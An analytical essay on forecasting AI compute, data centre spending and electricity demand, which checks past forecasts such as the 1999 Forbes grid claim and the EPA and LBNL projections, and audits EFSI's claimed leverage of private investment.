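The four companies' target is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, including a record $210 billion in the third quarter, and another quarter like that would bring them to the target.

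Analysts expect the same four companies to spend an average of $1.04 trillion in 2027, according to a note from the investment bank Jefferies reported in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). That would be a record, but spending growth would slow to 42%, from about 70% a year since 2024. If AI chips continue to become 30% more cost-effective each year, the compute that companies add would grow by a factor of about 1.85 (1.42 × 1.3) in 2027, down from 2.2 in 2026 by the same calculation.

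The four companies' projected spending is harder to reconcile with the IEA's central projection for electricity use, which the IEA estimates implies $3.9 trillion of investment in the world's data centres from 2026 to 2030. The four companies alone would spend about $1.77 trillion in 2026 and 2027. That would leave roughly $710 billion a year for the whole industry from 2028 to 2030, less than these four are spending in 2026. Some of their spending is on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, either spending will fall after 2027, a gigawatt of capacity will cost more than the IEA assumes, or data centres will use more electricity than it projects.

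The four companies have little cash left from their operations after capital spending. This free cash flow totaled $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. If cash from operations did not grow, spending another $310 billion a year would turn the surplus into a deficit of about $250 billion. Cash from operations probably will grow, since Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, but the companies would have to borrow to cover any shortfall.

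The largest builders have also committed much of the money already. الاقتصادية's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) puts the commitments of the five largest at over $3 trillion for leases, buildings, energy and equipment. These contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely. The total can't be added to the capital spending figures, because many of the purchases will appear there when the companies pay for them. It also doesn't show how much the companies will spend in any one year, since some contracts run for decades.

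Investors became more nervous in the autumn. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value on 29 October, its worst trading day ever, and Amazon's shares fell about 7% that evening. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that both companies had missed analysts' revenue and earnings forecasts, and that slower growth in Google's search business also worried investors. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its results, although it too was spending heavily. AI spending alone therefore does not explain these reactions.

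The bond market matters more than share prices for data centre construction because companies are turning to bonds to fund it. Jefferies found that lenders were demanding noticeably higher returns on corporate bonds, that insurance against default had become more expensive, and that investors were less willing to finance AI projects. Its strategist Christopher Wood thinks AI spending may peak in 2026, or at least pause. Companies had hardly changed their plans by the end of October, and Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

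### How much revenue the spending needs

The accounts of a cloud company give a rough answer. Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If companies spend $1 trillion in the same proportions and the buildings last 20 years, the annual cost is:

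- servers and networks: $650 billion ÷ 6 = $108 billion
- buildings: $350 billion ÷ 20 = $18 billion
- a 10% return for investors in the first year: $100 billion

One year of spending at this level requires about $226 billion of annual revenue, not counting the cost of electricity and staff. If the servers are worth replacing after four years, the figure is about $280 billion. Because these costs accumulate, companies that spent $1 trillion every year would need about $1.1 trillion of annual revenue after six years.

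Cahn put AI revenue at tens of billions of dollars a year at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the gap can close, because leading developers' revenue has tripled each year and, on that trend, would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. OpenAI's annualised revenue of $20 billion at the end of 2025 would reach $540 billion three years later if it tripled annually. Major developers told the IEA that their revenue had recently grown even faster, rising fivefold in a year. But few businesses this large have kept tripling every year, and part of the revenue may only replace what customers used to spend on other software.

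Epoch AI argues that AI would be worth trillions of dollars if it significantly raised productivity across the economy. Whether the spending makes sense therefore depends on what AI will be able to do, which a forecast of chip production can't show. Epoch AI lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks among the most credible reasons for growth to slow before 2030.

### Cases that change several assumptions together

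Scenario makers differ in how they connect these assumptions. In *Energy demand from AI* (2025), the IEA chooses a set of assumptions for a base case and each of three alternatives, then calculates the resulting electricity use.

| IEA case | Demand for AI | Supply of equipment and power | Use in 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Stronger | More resilient and flexible | over 1,700 |
| Base | Central | Central | about 1,200 |
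| High Efficiency | As in base case | As in base case, with more efficient technology | about 970 |
| Headwinds | Weaker | Local bottlenecks and tight supply | about 700 |

The Lift-Off and Headwinds scenarios each change demand and supply in the same direction, so a reader can't tell how much of the 1,000 TWh difference comes from people wanting more AI and how much from companies finding it easier to build. If the scarcest input limits growth, higher demand alone would add little to it while equipment is short.

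None of the three alternative scenarios combines strong demand with tight supply, as 2026 does. The IEA still left its central projection for 2030 almost unchanged, but it sees more potential for a higher outcome after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded.

The High Efficiency case also makes the debatable assumption that people would use the same amount of AI as in the base case. AI that needs less electricity would be cheaper to run, so people might use more of it.

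### Investment driven by expected returns

In the IEA's cases, the modellers choose how fast AI spreads. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment from the returns that AI is expected to bring. The model repeats a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research, which increases effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better software.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do for pay. Once automation begins in earnest, each tenfold increase adds the same share.
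3. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more investment.

An imaginary planner decides how much to invest at each point to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Investment can therefore rise long before AI earns much, as it has in reality.

GATE has no fixed supply limit. The planner can always buy chips faster by paying more for them. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), has a formula for this, which can be rearranged to give the price per chip as a multiple of its normal price:

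price multiple = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

Here *x* is the amount of compute bought in a year as a share of the existing stock, and *a* and *χ* control how quickly the price rises. Epoch AI considers values of *χ* above 2. With *a* = 1 and *χ* = 3, chosen here for illustration, adding 80% to the stock in a year doubles the price per chip, adding 125% multiplies it by 2.8, and adding 200% multiplies it by 4.3. The formula reasonably describes a shortage that money can ease, but not a gas turbine that no manufacturer can deliver before 2031.

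Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that under the model's standard settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of the world's output and far more than anyone invests. The figure is so high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, which would make it worth paying a great deal to automate their work sooner. The model also predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

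Two added assumptions are meant to make the model more realistic: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. With these assumptions, initial investment in the model falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still roughly 20 times what the four large American companies plan to spend in 2026.

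Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, though they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. GATE's lack of interest rates and competing companies seems especially important, because it means the planner can invest without a lender's agreement and without the risk that a rival will take the profits. The model also has nothing equivalent to bond investors' nervousness in late 2026. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The model helps explain why investment might keep rising ahead of revenue, but it gives no usable estimate of how much companies will invest.

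### Does coordination create compute or move it?

Europe 2031 uses scenarios to compare policies. In its default future, Europe's share of the world's AI compute rises from about 5% now to 8% in 2028, then falls back to slightly above 5% in 2031, when Europe has almost 21 GW. In the alternative future, European governments coordinate their compute policy and Europe's share reaches 15%. With a world total of 373 GW, that would be 56 GW, or 35 GW more than in the default future. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so the extra 35 GW would require about $1 trillion of investment.

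Europe 2031 assumes the 15% target and does not calculate how many gigawatts a particular subsidy, permit reform or purchase guarantee would produce. The difference between its two futures therefore reflects the size of that target and is not an estimate of what coordination would achieve.

The default future is based on a database of existing and announced European AI data centres of at least 10 MW. The team assumes that developers will build most of the announced ones, and expects projects that are not yet public to partly make up for any that fail.

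The two errors probably affect different years. Failed projects make the near-term figures too high. Europe should have around 2 GW at the end of 2026, and an 8% share in 2028 would be 8 GW even if the world total is only 100 GW. Europe would have to quadruple its capacity in two years, which is about how long one data centre takes to build, so most of those sites should already be under construction. If only half of the growth the database shows for 2026 to 2031 happens, Europe will have 11.5 GW in 2031, or 3% of the world total. Uptime Institute expects only a quarter of planned power to be used, which would put Europe's share below 2%.

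The figures for later years are too low because they leave out projects that have not yet been announced. A site announced in 2029 could open in 2031, but a database from 2026 cannot include it. The fall in Europe's share from 8% to 5% after 2028 may therefore be partly an artefact, because the world total comes from a forecast of chip supply and keeps growing after the list of European projects ends.

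Europe 2031 assigns about 15% of the chips to China, about 11% to the rest of the world outside the United States, and the remainder to the United States. The American share is a little under 70%, or roughly 255 GW in 2031. LBNL's reference case has all American data centres, including those without AI, reaching 148 GW of interconnection capacity in 2030. One more year of growth at the same pace would bring them to about 165 GW. Either LBNL's projection is far too low, or the United States will not be able to power its share of the chips.

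Europe 2031 argues that a European programme would not affect the world's total compute, because factories already make chips at close to maximum capacity and any chip installed in Europe is one that another region doesn't get. It expects the American share of the world's compute to fall by about nine percentage points, China's by about 1.5, and the rest of the world's slightly.

The argument holds if chips are the scarcest input. Suppose factories make enough chips for 80 GW in a year, and sites outside Europe can power 75 GW. If Europe raises its own capacity from 5 GW to 15 GW, the world still installs 80 GW, and Europe takes up to 10 GW from others. But if sites outside Europe can power only 65 GW, 10 GW of chips would sit unused without Europe's expansion, so the expansion raises the world total by 10 GW.

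The memory shortage supports Europe 2031's view until the end of 2027. But most of the extra European capacity would open in 2030 and 2031, when power could be the tighter limit, especially in the United States. Europe 2031 expects lithography machines to limit chip production then, which would again support its view. In a footnote, the team accepts that European sites could bring data centres online faster if they offered quicker access to power, but considers even the direction of the effect unclear. Coordinated buying might also give chip and memory makers the confidence to expand, which neither future includes.

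Whether investment adds compute or only moves it may not matter to a European government that wants compute on its own territory. But estimating the global benefits requires knowing which input was scarce, because moving a data centre from Texas to Norway creates no additional compute.

### How errors grow with time

Small differences in assumed growth soon lead to large differences in the projected total. The table starts from the 20 million H100e that companies had sold by the end of 2025.

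| End of year | Stock at 2.25x a year (million H100e) | Stock at 1.8x a year (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 45 | 36 | 1.25 |
| 2027 | 101 | 65 | 1.6 |
| 2028 | 228 | 117 | 2.0 |
| 2029 | 513 | 210 | 2.4 |
| 2030 | 1,153 | 378 | 3.1 |

The slower path reaches the faster path's end-of-2030 total almost two years later. A 25% difference in the first year is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates of past sales, so a forecast can look accurate after one year and still be wrong by a factor of three after five.

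An error in the starting level does less damage. At growth of 2.25x a year, the stock doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln 2.25 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. If a forecaster overestimates the world's current compute by a factor of two but gets the growth rate right, the forecast date for reaching any higher level will be about ten months too early. A prediction that AI will reach a certain ability when the world has 100 million H100e would be early by the same amount.

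The error is smaller still if better software can make up for missing chips. Research cited in the GATE paper found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every nine to 16 months. Together with 2.25x growth in hardware, that doubles effective compute every five to six months, so having half the projected number of chips delays the date by only that long.

A twofold error in the estimated level of compute shifts projected dates by 14 months if compute grows 1.8x a year, but by more than three years if it grows 1.25x a year, the rate Europe 2031 projects by 2031. People who use compute to predict AI progress can therefore tolerate a rough count of chips while growth is fast, but need a much more accurate one if it slows.

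Errors also multiply along a chain of assumptions. A forecast of electricity use might multiply the number of chips by power per chip, utilisation and PUE. If all four are 20% too high, the result is 1.2⁴, or about 2.1 times the true value. If each is typically wrong by 20% but the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by about 44%.

### Why a range of scenarios has no fixed probability

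How likely the actual outcome is to fall within a range of scenarios depends on how the inputs are related, which the range does not show. Suppose a forecaster picks a high value for each of five inputs, each with a 10% chance of being exceeded. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all five exceed their high values is one in 100,000. If one cause drives them all, such as investors' enthusiasm for AI, the chance is one in ten. The forecaster would publish the same upper limit in both cases. LBNL's combined range likewise does not show how likely the actual outcome is to fall within it.

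A range also leaves out combinations that nobody thought to include. The IEA's alternatives, for example, don't combine strong demand with tight supply. The number of scenarios also doesn't indicate how likely each one is. The futures in Europe 2031 aren't each 50% likely just because there are two of them, and the middle of the IEA's range isn't more probable just because it has cases on either side.

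Scenarios may agree because they share a source. Europe 2031 took its world total and China's future share from the AI Futures Project, so its agreement with that group's forecast does not independently support either figure.

### Projections that change what they predict

A forecast of AI compute can change how much of it companies build. If a memory maker believes that demand will triple, it builds a factory, which makes it possible to meet that demand. If it doubts the forecast and waits, the resulting shortage makes the forecast too high. Cahn describes this caution among chip suppliers. TSMC's revenue had grown 50% since 2022 while its capital spending had grown only 10%, and its managers were questioning their customers' customers before deciding how much to expand.

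Projections can also turn out wrong because people respond to them. A forecast of a turbine shortage encourages manufacturers to expand, which may prevent the shortage. A forecast of enormous electricity demand can alarm residents and lead a state to pause construction.

Lenders' beliefs may have the fastest effect. In GATE, initial investment falls from 24% to 15% of world output when the model limits developers' share of the benefits and adds investors' doubts about how much work AI can automate. The doubts account for most of the fall, since limiting developers' share barely changes investment, and the technology stays the same throughout. The percentages are unrealistic, but it is plausible that doubt would reduce investment in companies that now need outside money, and that confidence would raise it. If the analysts who expect $1.04 trillion of spending in 2027 convince lenders that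 the revenue will follow, the companies will find it easier to borrow the money. An accurate forecast would then be weaker evidence for the forecaster's method, because the forecast itself would have helped bring about the spending.

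## How earlier forecasts of computing and electricity demand turned out

Nobody can check the forecasts for 2030 yet, but the target dates of several older forecasts of computing and electricity demand have passed. Most of those forecasts were too high. The main exception was LBNL's 2016 forecast that data centre electricity use would stay almost flat, when in fact it soon began to climb.

### Half the grid for computers

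In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet accounted for about 8% of US electricity demand, and all computers and chips for about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the emails in which Mills defended it to Lovins, an energy analyst.

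Huber and Mills multiplied the number of devices by the electricity each one used. They assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts and that the average user was online for 12 hours a week, and concluded that the equipment used about 1,000 kWh a year. Those inputs give 624 kWh, though Huber and Mills believed that office workers spent longer online.

Mills's wattage assumptions were a bigger problem. Berkeley Lab (LBNL, 2001) reported measuring 135 watts for a typical computer and monitor. Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) put the figure at 200 watts in *Sorry, Wrong Number*, including accessories and supporting equipment. Mills had also assumed 1,000 watts for every router, when most drew 40 watts or less.

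Using measurements like these, Jonathan Koomey's group at LBNL estimated that office and network equipment used 74 TWh in 1999, or 2% of US electricity. Including telephone exchanges and the manufacture of chips and computers brought the total to 3%, less than a quarter of the 13% in Forbes. The group found that the 8% estimate for the internet was at least eight times too high.

Koomey and colleagues also showed that the ten-year forecast was implausible even if the 13% was right. If computers used half of the electricity that the US government expected the country to need in 2010, everything else would have to use about a third less than in 1999. Yet the government expected the number of households to grow by 12% and industrial output by 32% over the same period. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to Trellis' *Stop worrying about IT power consumption*. That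 figure excludes computers in homes and offices, but these could not have raised the share to half.

A coal industry group had sponsored part of Mills's research. Investors took the numbers seriously, and Koomey and colleagues found five investment bank reports that repeated them with little or no mention that they were disputed. In 2000, a large manufacturer of power generators considered changing its strategy because it expected electricity demand to grow faster.

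Mills pointed out to Lovins that a government survey had attributed 4% of the country's electricity use in 1995 to computers in commercial buildings. Four years after the Forbes article, Huber and Mills wrote on the Manhattan Institute's website that later research had shown they were right. National statistics suggest otherwise. US electricity use grew more slowly from 1996 to 2000 than in the previous four years, even though the economy grew faster and internet use was booming.

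### Internet traffic and the fibre glut

In the same years, executives and officials often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. A common version was every 100 days, or about 12.5x a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a researcher at AT&T Labs, found that traffic had roughly doubled each year since 1997. He explains in *Internet growth* that the claim had been briefly true in 1995 and 1996, and that people kept repeating it after growth slowed.

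Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimated monthly traffic on the main American networks:

| December | Traffic (terabytes a month) | Average annual growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | – |
| 1994 | 16 | 2.0x |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6x |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 1.9x–2.2x |

If traffic had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996, it would have been more than 1,000 times higher in 2000 than it was. Few people could check the claim that it was doubling this fast against data. The US government funded the main network and published its traffic until the end of 1994, but most of the private companies that replaced it kept their figures secret. Some of these companies benefited from the claim. In 2000, the head of Level 3, which sold network capacity, told financial analysts that the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand. Odlyzko later collected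 other people's recollections in *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, and associated the 100-day version with WorldCom and its internet business, UUNet.

Many people also believed that users would quickly fill any new capacity. Britain's academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998 and reported brisk use of the new link in a press release. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, traffic grew 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. At those rates, traffic grew about 20-fold over the period and capacity about 100-fold.

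Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecom crash of 2000 to investors realising that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded traffic. They thought supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling annually. But in *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko expected the glut of fibre to last a long time.

Internet traffic was growing faster than traffic on any other communications service, but investors still lost money because companies had built for much faster growth. Investors in AI data centres could lose money in the same way if compute use doubled each year but companies had built for it to triple.

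### Two American data centre projections

Data centre electricity use in the United States roughly doubled from 2000 to 2005. In a 2007 report to Congress, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected that it would nearly double again, from about 61 TWh in 2006 to more than 100 TWh in 2011, if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace. Data centres' 2% share of US electricity use in 2010 implies that they used just under 80 TWh that year. Shehabi and colleagues estimated an even lower figure, about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, and found that use had grown little since about 2010.

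The EPA had also described how operators could use less electricity, and many operators adopted such measures. Companies moved work from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres, which had better cooling and kept their servers busier. Manufacturers made servers that drew less power when idle. The projection may have been too high partly because the industry responded to the problem the EPA had described.

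*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that computing in the world's data centres grew about 6.5-fold from 2010 to 2018, while their electricity use rose only 6%. Electricity use per unit of computing therefore fell by about 20% a year.

LBNL's 2016 report projected that this would continue in the United States, with electricity use rising 4% from 2014 to reach 73 TWh in 2020. Shehabi and colleagues now estimate that use had already reached 76 TWh in 2018. The two levels are close, but LBNL has since lowered its estimate for 2014 from about 70 TWh to about 60 TWh. By the newer figures, use grew by about a quarter in four years, compared with the 4% that the 2016 report projected over six years.

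The number of servers had started to rise in 2017, and those with AI chips had become numerous enough to affect the total. Data centres used 176 TWh in 2023. The 2016 projection ended in 2020, but a planner who assumed that use would stay at 73 TWh would have underestimated 2023 use by almost 60%, a much larger error than the EPA's. Koomey and Masanet, who had both studied exaggerated estimates of computing's electricity use, were among the report's authors.

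### Twelve utilities in the American West

Utilities have a similar history of errors in forecasting total electricity demand. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared the plans that 12 western utilities made between 2003 and 2007 with what happened up to 2014. These were the largest utilities in the region that had to file such plans, apart from three in California that planned under different rules.

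Eleven of the 12 overestimated growth in electricity use. On average, they expected growth of 1.6% a year, but actual growth was about zero. Eight of the 11 that forecast peak demand also overestimated its growth.

Carvallo and colleagues also added up each utility's yearly errors and divided the total by the electricity its customers used. The forecasts ranged from 19% too high at Portland General Electric to 2% too low at NorthWestern Energy, and were about 7.5% too high for all 12 utilities together. This error is much smaller than those in forecasts of computing, because total electricity demand changes slowly.

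The utilities' forecasts were too high mainly because of their assumptions about the economy. None foresaw the severe recession that began in 2008, and many then expected a quick recovery. Avista, a utility in the Pacific Northwest, said in its 2009 plan that the recession would end by 2011 and still projected growth of 1.7% a year over 20 years. It did not report a recovery in local population and employment growth until 2015. Energy efficiency programmes also reduced demand more than some utilities had expected, but this mattered much less.

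Better models might have helped a little. *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning (2018)*, a journal article based on the same research, reports only a mild correlation between a model's complexity and its accuracy. Utilities with many industrial customers tended to make larger errors, because factories often announce expansions but rarely announce closures in advance. Data centre developers similarly have reason to announce new sites more readily than cancellations.

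The utilities revised their forecasts downwards as demand stalled, but not by enough. They also added about as much generating capacity as they had planned, partly to replace old plants. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that something other than demand growth drove many of these additions. If so, a more accurate forecast would not by itself have prevented overbuilding.

*Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) found that projections from 2009 to 2023 were also typically too high among utilities and grid operators that produce about three quarters of US electricity. Nvidia, which has an interest in easing concerns about AI's power use, paid for the report.

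### Koomey's warning and the case that AI is different

Koomey argues that people habitually exaggerate how much electricity computing uses. In an August 2026 talk, also called *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, he gave as examples the 1999 article, the claims about internet traffic, and a claim that a wireless handheld organiser used as much electricity as a refrigerator. That last claim overstated the organiser's electricity use by a factor of 2,000.

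Koomey also gave reasons to expect such errors now. Utilities and data centre developers have incentives to overstate demand, he said, and AI companies charge less than their services cost to run, so demand may weaken as prices rise. He expects impressive growth in AI electricity use in the near term but thinks nobody knows what will happen after that. He thinks the usual forecasts are probably near the high end of the plausible range.

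The opposing argument is that AI has ended the conditions that kept electricity use flat. Some of the earlier savings came from changes that companies can make only once, such as closing inefficient server rooms. Cooling also offers less room for improvement than it once did. At LBNL's estimated PUE of 1.136 for buildings that house AI equipment, eliminating all overhead, including cooling, would save 12% of the electricity.

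The larger difference is that computing now grows much faster than efficiency. From 2010 to 2018, computing grew by about 26% a year and efficiency by about 25%, so electricity use barely rose. The compute in AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5x a year, while leading chips have become 1.4x as efficient each year. The power needed by each quarter's new chips therefore grows about 1.8x a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). That power would stop growing only if growth in compute sales slowed to 1.4x a year.

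Mills (2025), in *Testimony of Mark P. Mills*, told Congress that data centres' power demand has risen because efficiency makes computing cheaper, which leads people to use much more of it. This can happen, but in the 2010s efficiency improved about sixfold in eight years and electricity use hardly changed. Koomey, Schmidt and Das accept that AI researchers have so far used efficiency gains to build larger models, so Mills's argument fits AI better than it fitted the cloud computing of the 2010s.

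### What happened from 2023 to 2026

Total US electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023. Koomey, Schmidt and Das cited this in February 2025 as evidence against an explosion in demand. They noted that utilities' 2023 forecasts were much higher than earlier ones, projecting growth of 26% by 2033, or about 2.4% a year.

Growth over the next two years was close to those forecasts. In his 2026 talk, Koomey reported 2.1% for 2024 and 2.4% for 2025. The comparison is rough because the forecasts did not cover every utility, but it shows no sign yet of the usual overestimate. Data centres accounted for roughly two fifths of the national increase in 2025 if their use rose from 192 TWh to about 234 TWh that year, as LBNL's model implies.

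Forecasts of data centre electricity use have also risen. Koomey, Schmidt and Das described EPRI's highest projection at the time, about 8% of US electricity in 2030, as extremely high. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) now gives a range of 9% to 17%, and Smith and colleagues give a similar one. The 8% projection assumed that electric cars and heating would greatly increase total electricity use, which makes data centres' share smaller. The new ranges are also forecasts, so they can't prove the old one wrong.

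Other evidence supports Koomey. LBNL's estimate for 2024 was at the low end of its earlier range, and developers have requested far more grid capacity than they are likely to build. Koomey (2026) reports in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* that electricity demand has grown significantly in only one of four major utility areas in Ohio in recent years, and that many states have seen no growth at all.

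So far, AI's electricity use has grown about as fast as people who consider AI different from earlier computing would expect. Koomey's criticism applies best to forecasts based on grid requests. His doubts about later years remain untested, because forecasts made since 2023 can be checked against only two or three years of results.

### Bias, horizon and turning points

The table also includes a case from before the internet, a Washington State agency that began building five nuclear plants. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the growth that the agency's forecasters had relied on.

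| Year | Claim | Horizon | Result | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest will keep growing 7% a year | 1980s | Far too high | Energy shocks ended the trend |
| 1999 | Computers and chips use 13% of US electricity | Present | About 3% | Assumed too much power per device |
| 1999 | Half the US grid will power the digital economy | About 2009 | Data centres used about 2% in 2010 | Ignored efficiency gains |
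| 1997–2000 | Internet traffic doubles every 100 days | Open-ended | Doubled about once a year | Extended a two-year surge |
| 2003–2007 | Demand at 12 western utilities will grow 1.6% a year | 2014 | About zero growth | Expected a stronger economy |
| 2007 | US data centres will use over 100 TWh | 2011 | Under 80 TWh in 2010 | Efficiency improved faster |
| 2016 | US data centres will use 73 TWh | 2020 | 76 TWh by 2018 and rising fast | Missed the growth in AI servers |

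Six of the seven claims were too high. If the claims were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of at least six being too high would be only 6%. But the three claims from around 1999 came from the same internet boom, and the 2008 recession probably affected both the utilities' and the EPA's projections. That leaves about four separate episodes, three with overestimates and one with an underestimate. Without any bias, the chance of at least three overestimates in four episodes would be 31%, so this is weak evidence of a general bias toward overestimation.

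The way these cases were selected further weakens the evidence. People remember the Forbes article and the unfinished nuclear plants because the errors were so large, while accurate forecasts attract little attention. Carvallo and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing utilities for their size, but all 12 went through the same recession.

The cases more strongly support the idea that forecasters miss changes in trend. The Washington forecasters, the people who repeated the claim about internet traffic, and the utilities all expected fast growth to continue after it had slowed or was about to slow. LBNL's 2016 report projected flat electricity use just before growth resumed. Overestimates may be more common in this list only because it includes more slowdowns than accelerations.

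A trend has more time to change over a longer horizon. The 2016 projection was close to the actual level after two years, but its trend would have been badly wrong after seven. The IEA forecast 2025 successfully and the AI 2027 compute forecast has started well, but both results cover short periods, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2030. RMI's *Planners have tools to manage large load forecast uncertainty* reports that the national association of state utility regulators now recommends testing past forecasts against outcomes, which would produce a larger and less selective set of cases.

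There is no good basis yet for cutting every forecast by a fixed percentage to correct for past exaggeration. LBNL's 2016 projection was too low, so cutting it would have made it less accurate. Forecasts for 2030 now assume rapid growth, so they are most likely to be too high if AI spending or chip production slows before then.

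## How much private investment public money brings in

A claim that public money brought in private investment depends on what companies would have done without the money, so it is harder to check than a forecast of AI compute, which anyone can check once its target date arrives. The best-documented case is the European Fund for Strategic Investments (EFSI), which the EU launched in 2015. EFSI did not focus on AI, but similar claims are made about newer programmes for AI and chips.

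### How guarantees and grants attract investors

A guarantor covers losses that a lender would otherwise bear. Suppose the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, wants to make €4 million of risky loans but can't accept the likely losses. If the EU promises to cover the first €1 million of losses, the EIB can make the loans. If the loans pay for a third of the borrowers' projects and other investors pay for the rest, total investment is €12 million, or 12 times the guarantee, so the leverage ratio is 12. The European Court of Auditors' *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025) gives averages close to these for the fund's largest group of loans.

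Two programmes with the same leverage ratio can cost taxpayers very different amounts, because a guarantee costs public money only when borrowers default, while a government that awards a grant expects to spend all of it. By the end of 2023, lenders had claimed about €309 million under EFSI's €26 billion guarantee, or just over 1%, although some of the financing runs until 2080.

A grant can make an unprofitable project worth building. Suppose a factory costs €100 million and investors expect to earn the equivalent of €90 million from it. With a €15 million grant, they go ahead, and the leverage ratio is 6.7 (€100 million divided by €15 million). If they had expected to earn €110 million, they would have built the factory without the grant and kept the money as extra profit.

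EU documents use two similar terms for different ratios. The "multiplier effect" counts all the investment in a project, while the "leverage effect" leaves out the recipient's own money. In its first audit of the European Fund for Strategic Investments (EFSI), in 2019, the European Court of Auditors cited an EU loan programme with a target multiplier effect of 18 and a target leverage effect of 9. EFSI's headline ratio is a multiplier effect.

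### From €33.5 billion to €500 billion

EFSI was a response to the slump after the 2008 financial crisis. By 2014, investment in the EU was about €430 billion below its 2007 peak. The EU provided the €26 billion guarantee and the EIB added €7.5 billion of its own money. Planners assumed that each euro would support €3 of financing from the EIB and its subsidiary for small businesses, the European Investment Fund (EIF), and that each euro of financing would be part of €5 of investment:

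€33.5 billion × 3 × 5 ≈ €500 billion

The EIB and EIF reported that EFSI had mobilised €503 billion by the end of 2022. They put the ratio at 16.08, which implies they divided by about €31 billion. Dividing by the full €33.5 billion gives 15.

Of the €503 billion, the EIB and EIF reported that €363 billion was private finance, or about €10.80 for each euro of the €33.5 billion. The rest came from public sources, including the two lenders themselves.

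Part of the total was also assumed. The method estimated what small businesses would invest by multiplying the maximum financing available to them by 1.4.

### What the auditors subtracted

In 2025 the European Court of Auditors estimated that the €503 billion was too high by €131 billion, or 26%.

| Reason for the correction | Change (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Financing that had not yet reached businesses | −77.4 |
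| Investment due to other EU programmes | −46.1 |
| Loans that the EIB had partly cancelled | −7.4 |
| Use of old estimates for completed loan portfolios | −2.0 |
| Completed projects that were larger than estimated | +2.2 |
| Total | −130.7 |

The largest error came from counting €7.8 billion that banks and investment funds had signed contracts for but not yet passed on to businesses. The method multiplied this sum by about ten, adding €77.4 billion to a total that the Commission's budget documents described as "investments made by final recipients".

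Most of this money was for equity funds, which can take years to find companies to invest in. If the funds eventually invest it all as expected, this part of the error will disappear and the total will be about €450 billion, giving a ratio of 13.4. But progress was slow, and the figure was still €77.1 billion at the end of 2023.

The second error arose because EFSI topped up several existing EU guarantee programmes, and the EIF credited it with all €127.7 billion of the investment that they supported together. The guarantees behind that investment came to €5.3 billion, of which only €3.4 billion (64%) was within the limits for EFSI's contribution. The auditors therefore credited EFSI with 64% of the investment, or €81.6 billion.

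The correction for cancelled loans is less certain. The EIB had cancelled about €3 billion of financing across 97 projects without updating its estimates. For 66 of those projects, the auditors assumed that investment fell in proportion to the loan, but some borrowers may have found another lender and built the whole project.

With all the corrections, EFSI's leverage ratio is:

(€503 billion − €131 billion) ÷ €33.5 billion = 11.1

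In one case from the 2019 audit, the EIB first approved a loan for 29% of an infrastructure project's cost, then reduced it to 9% when existing investors provided more. The smaller loan raised investment per euro lent from 3.4 to 11. The EIB reported a ratio of about 53 for the project. It replied that its involvement had attracted the other investors, who could not have closed the funding gap without it.

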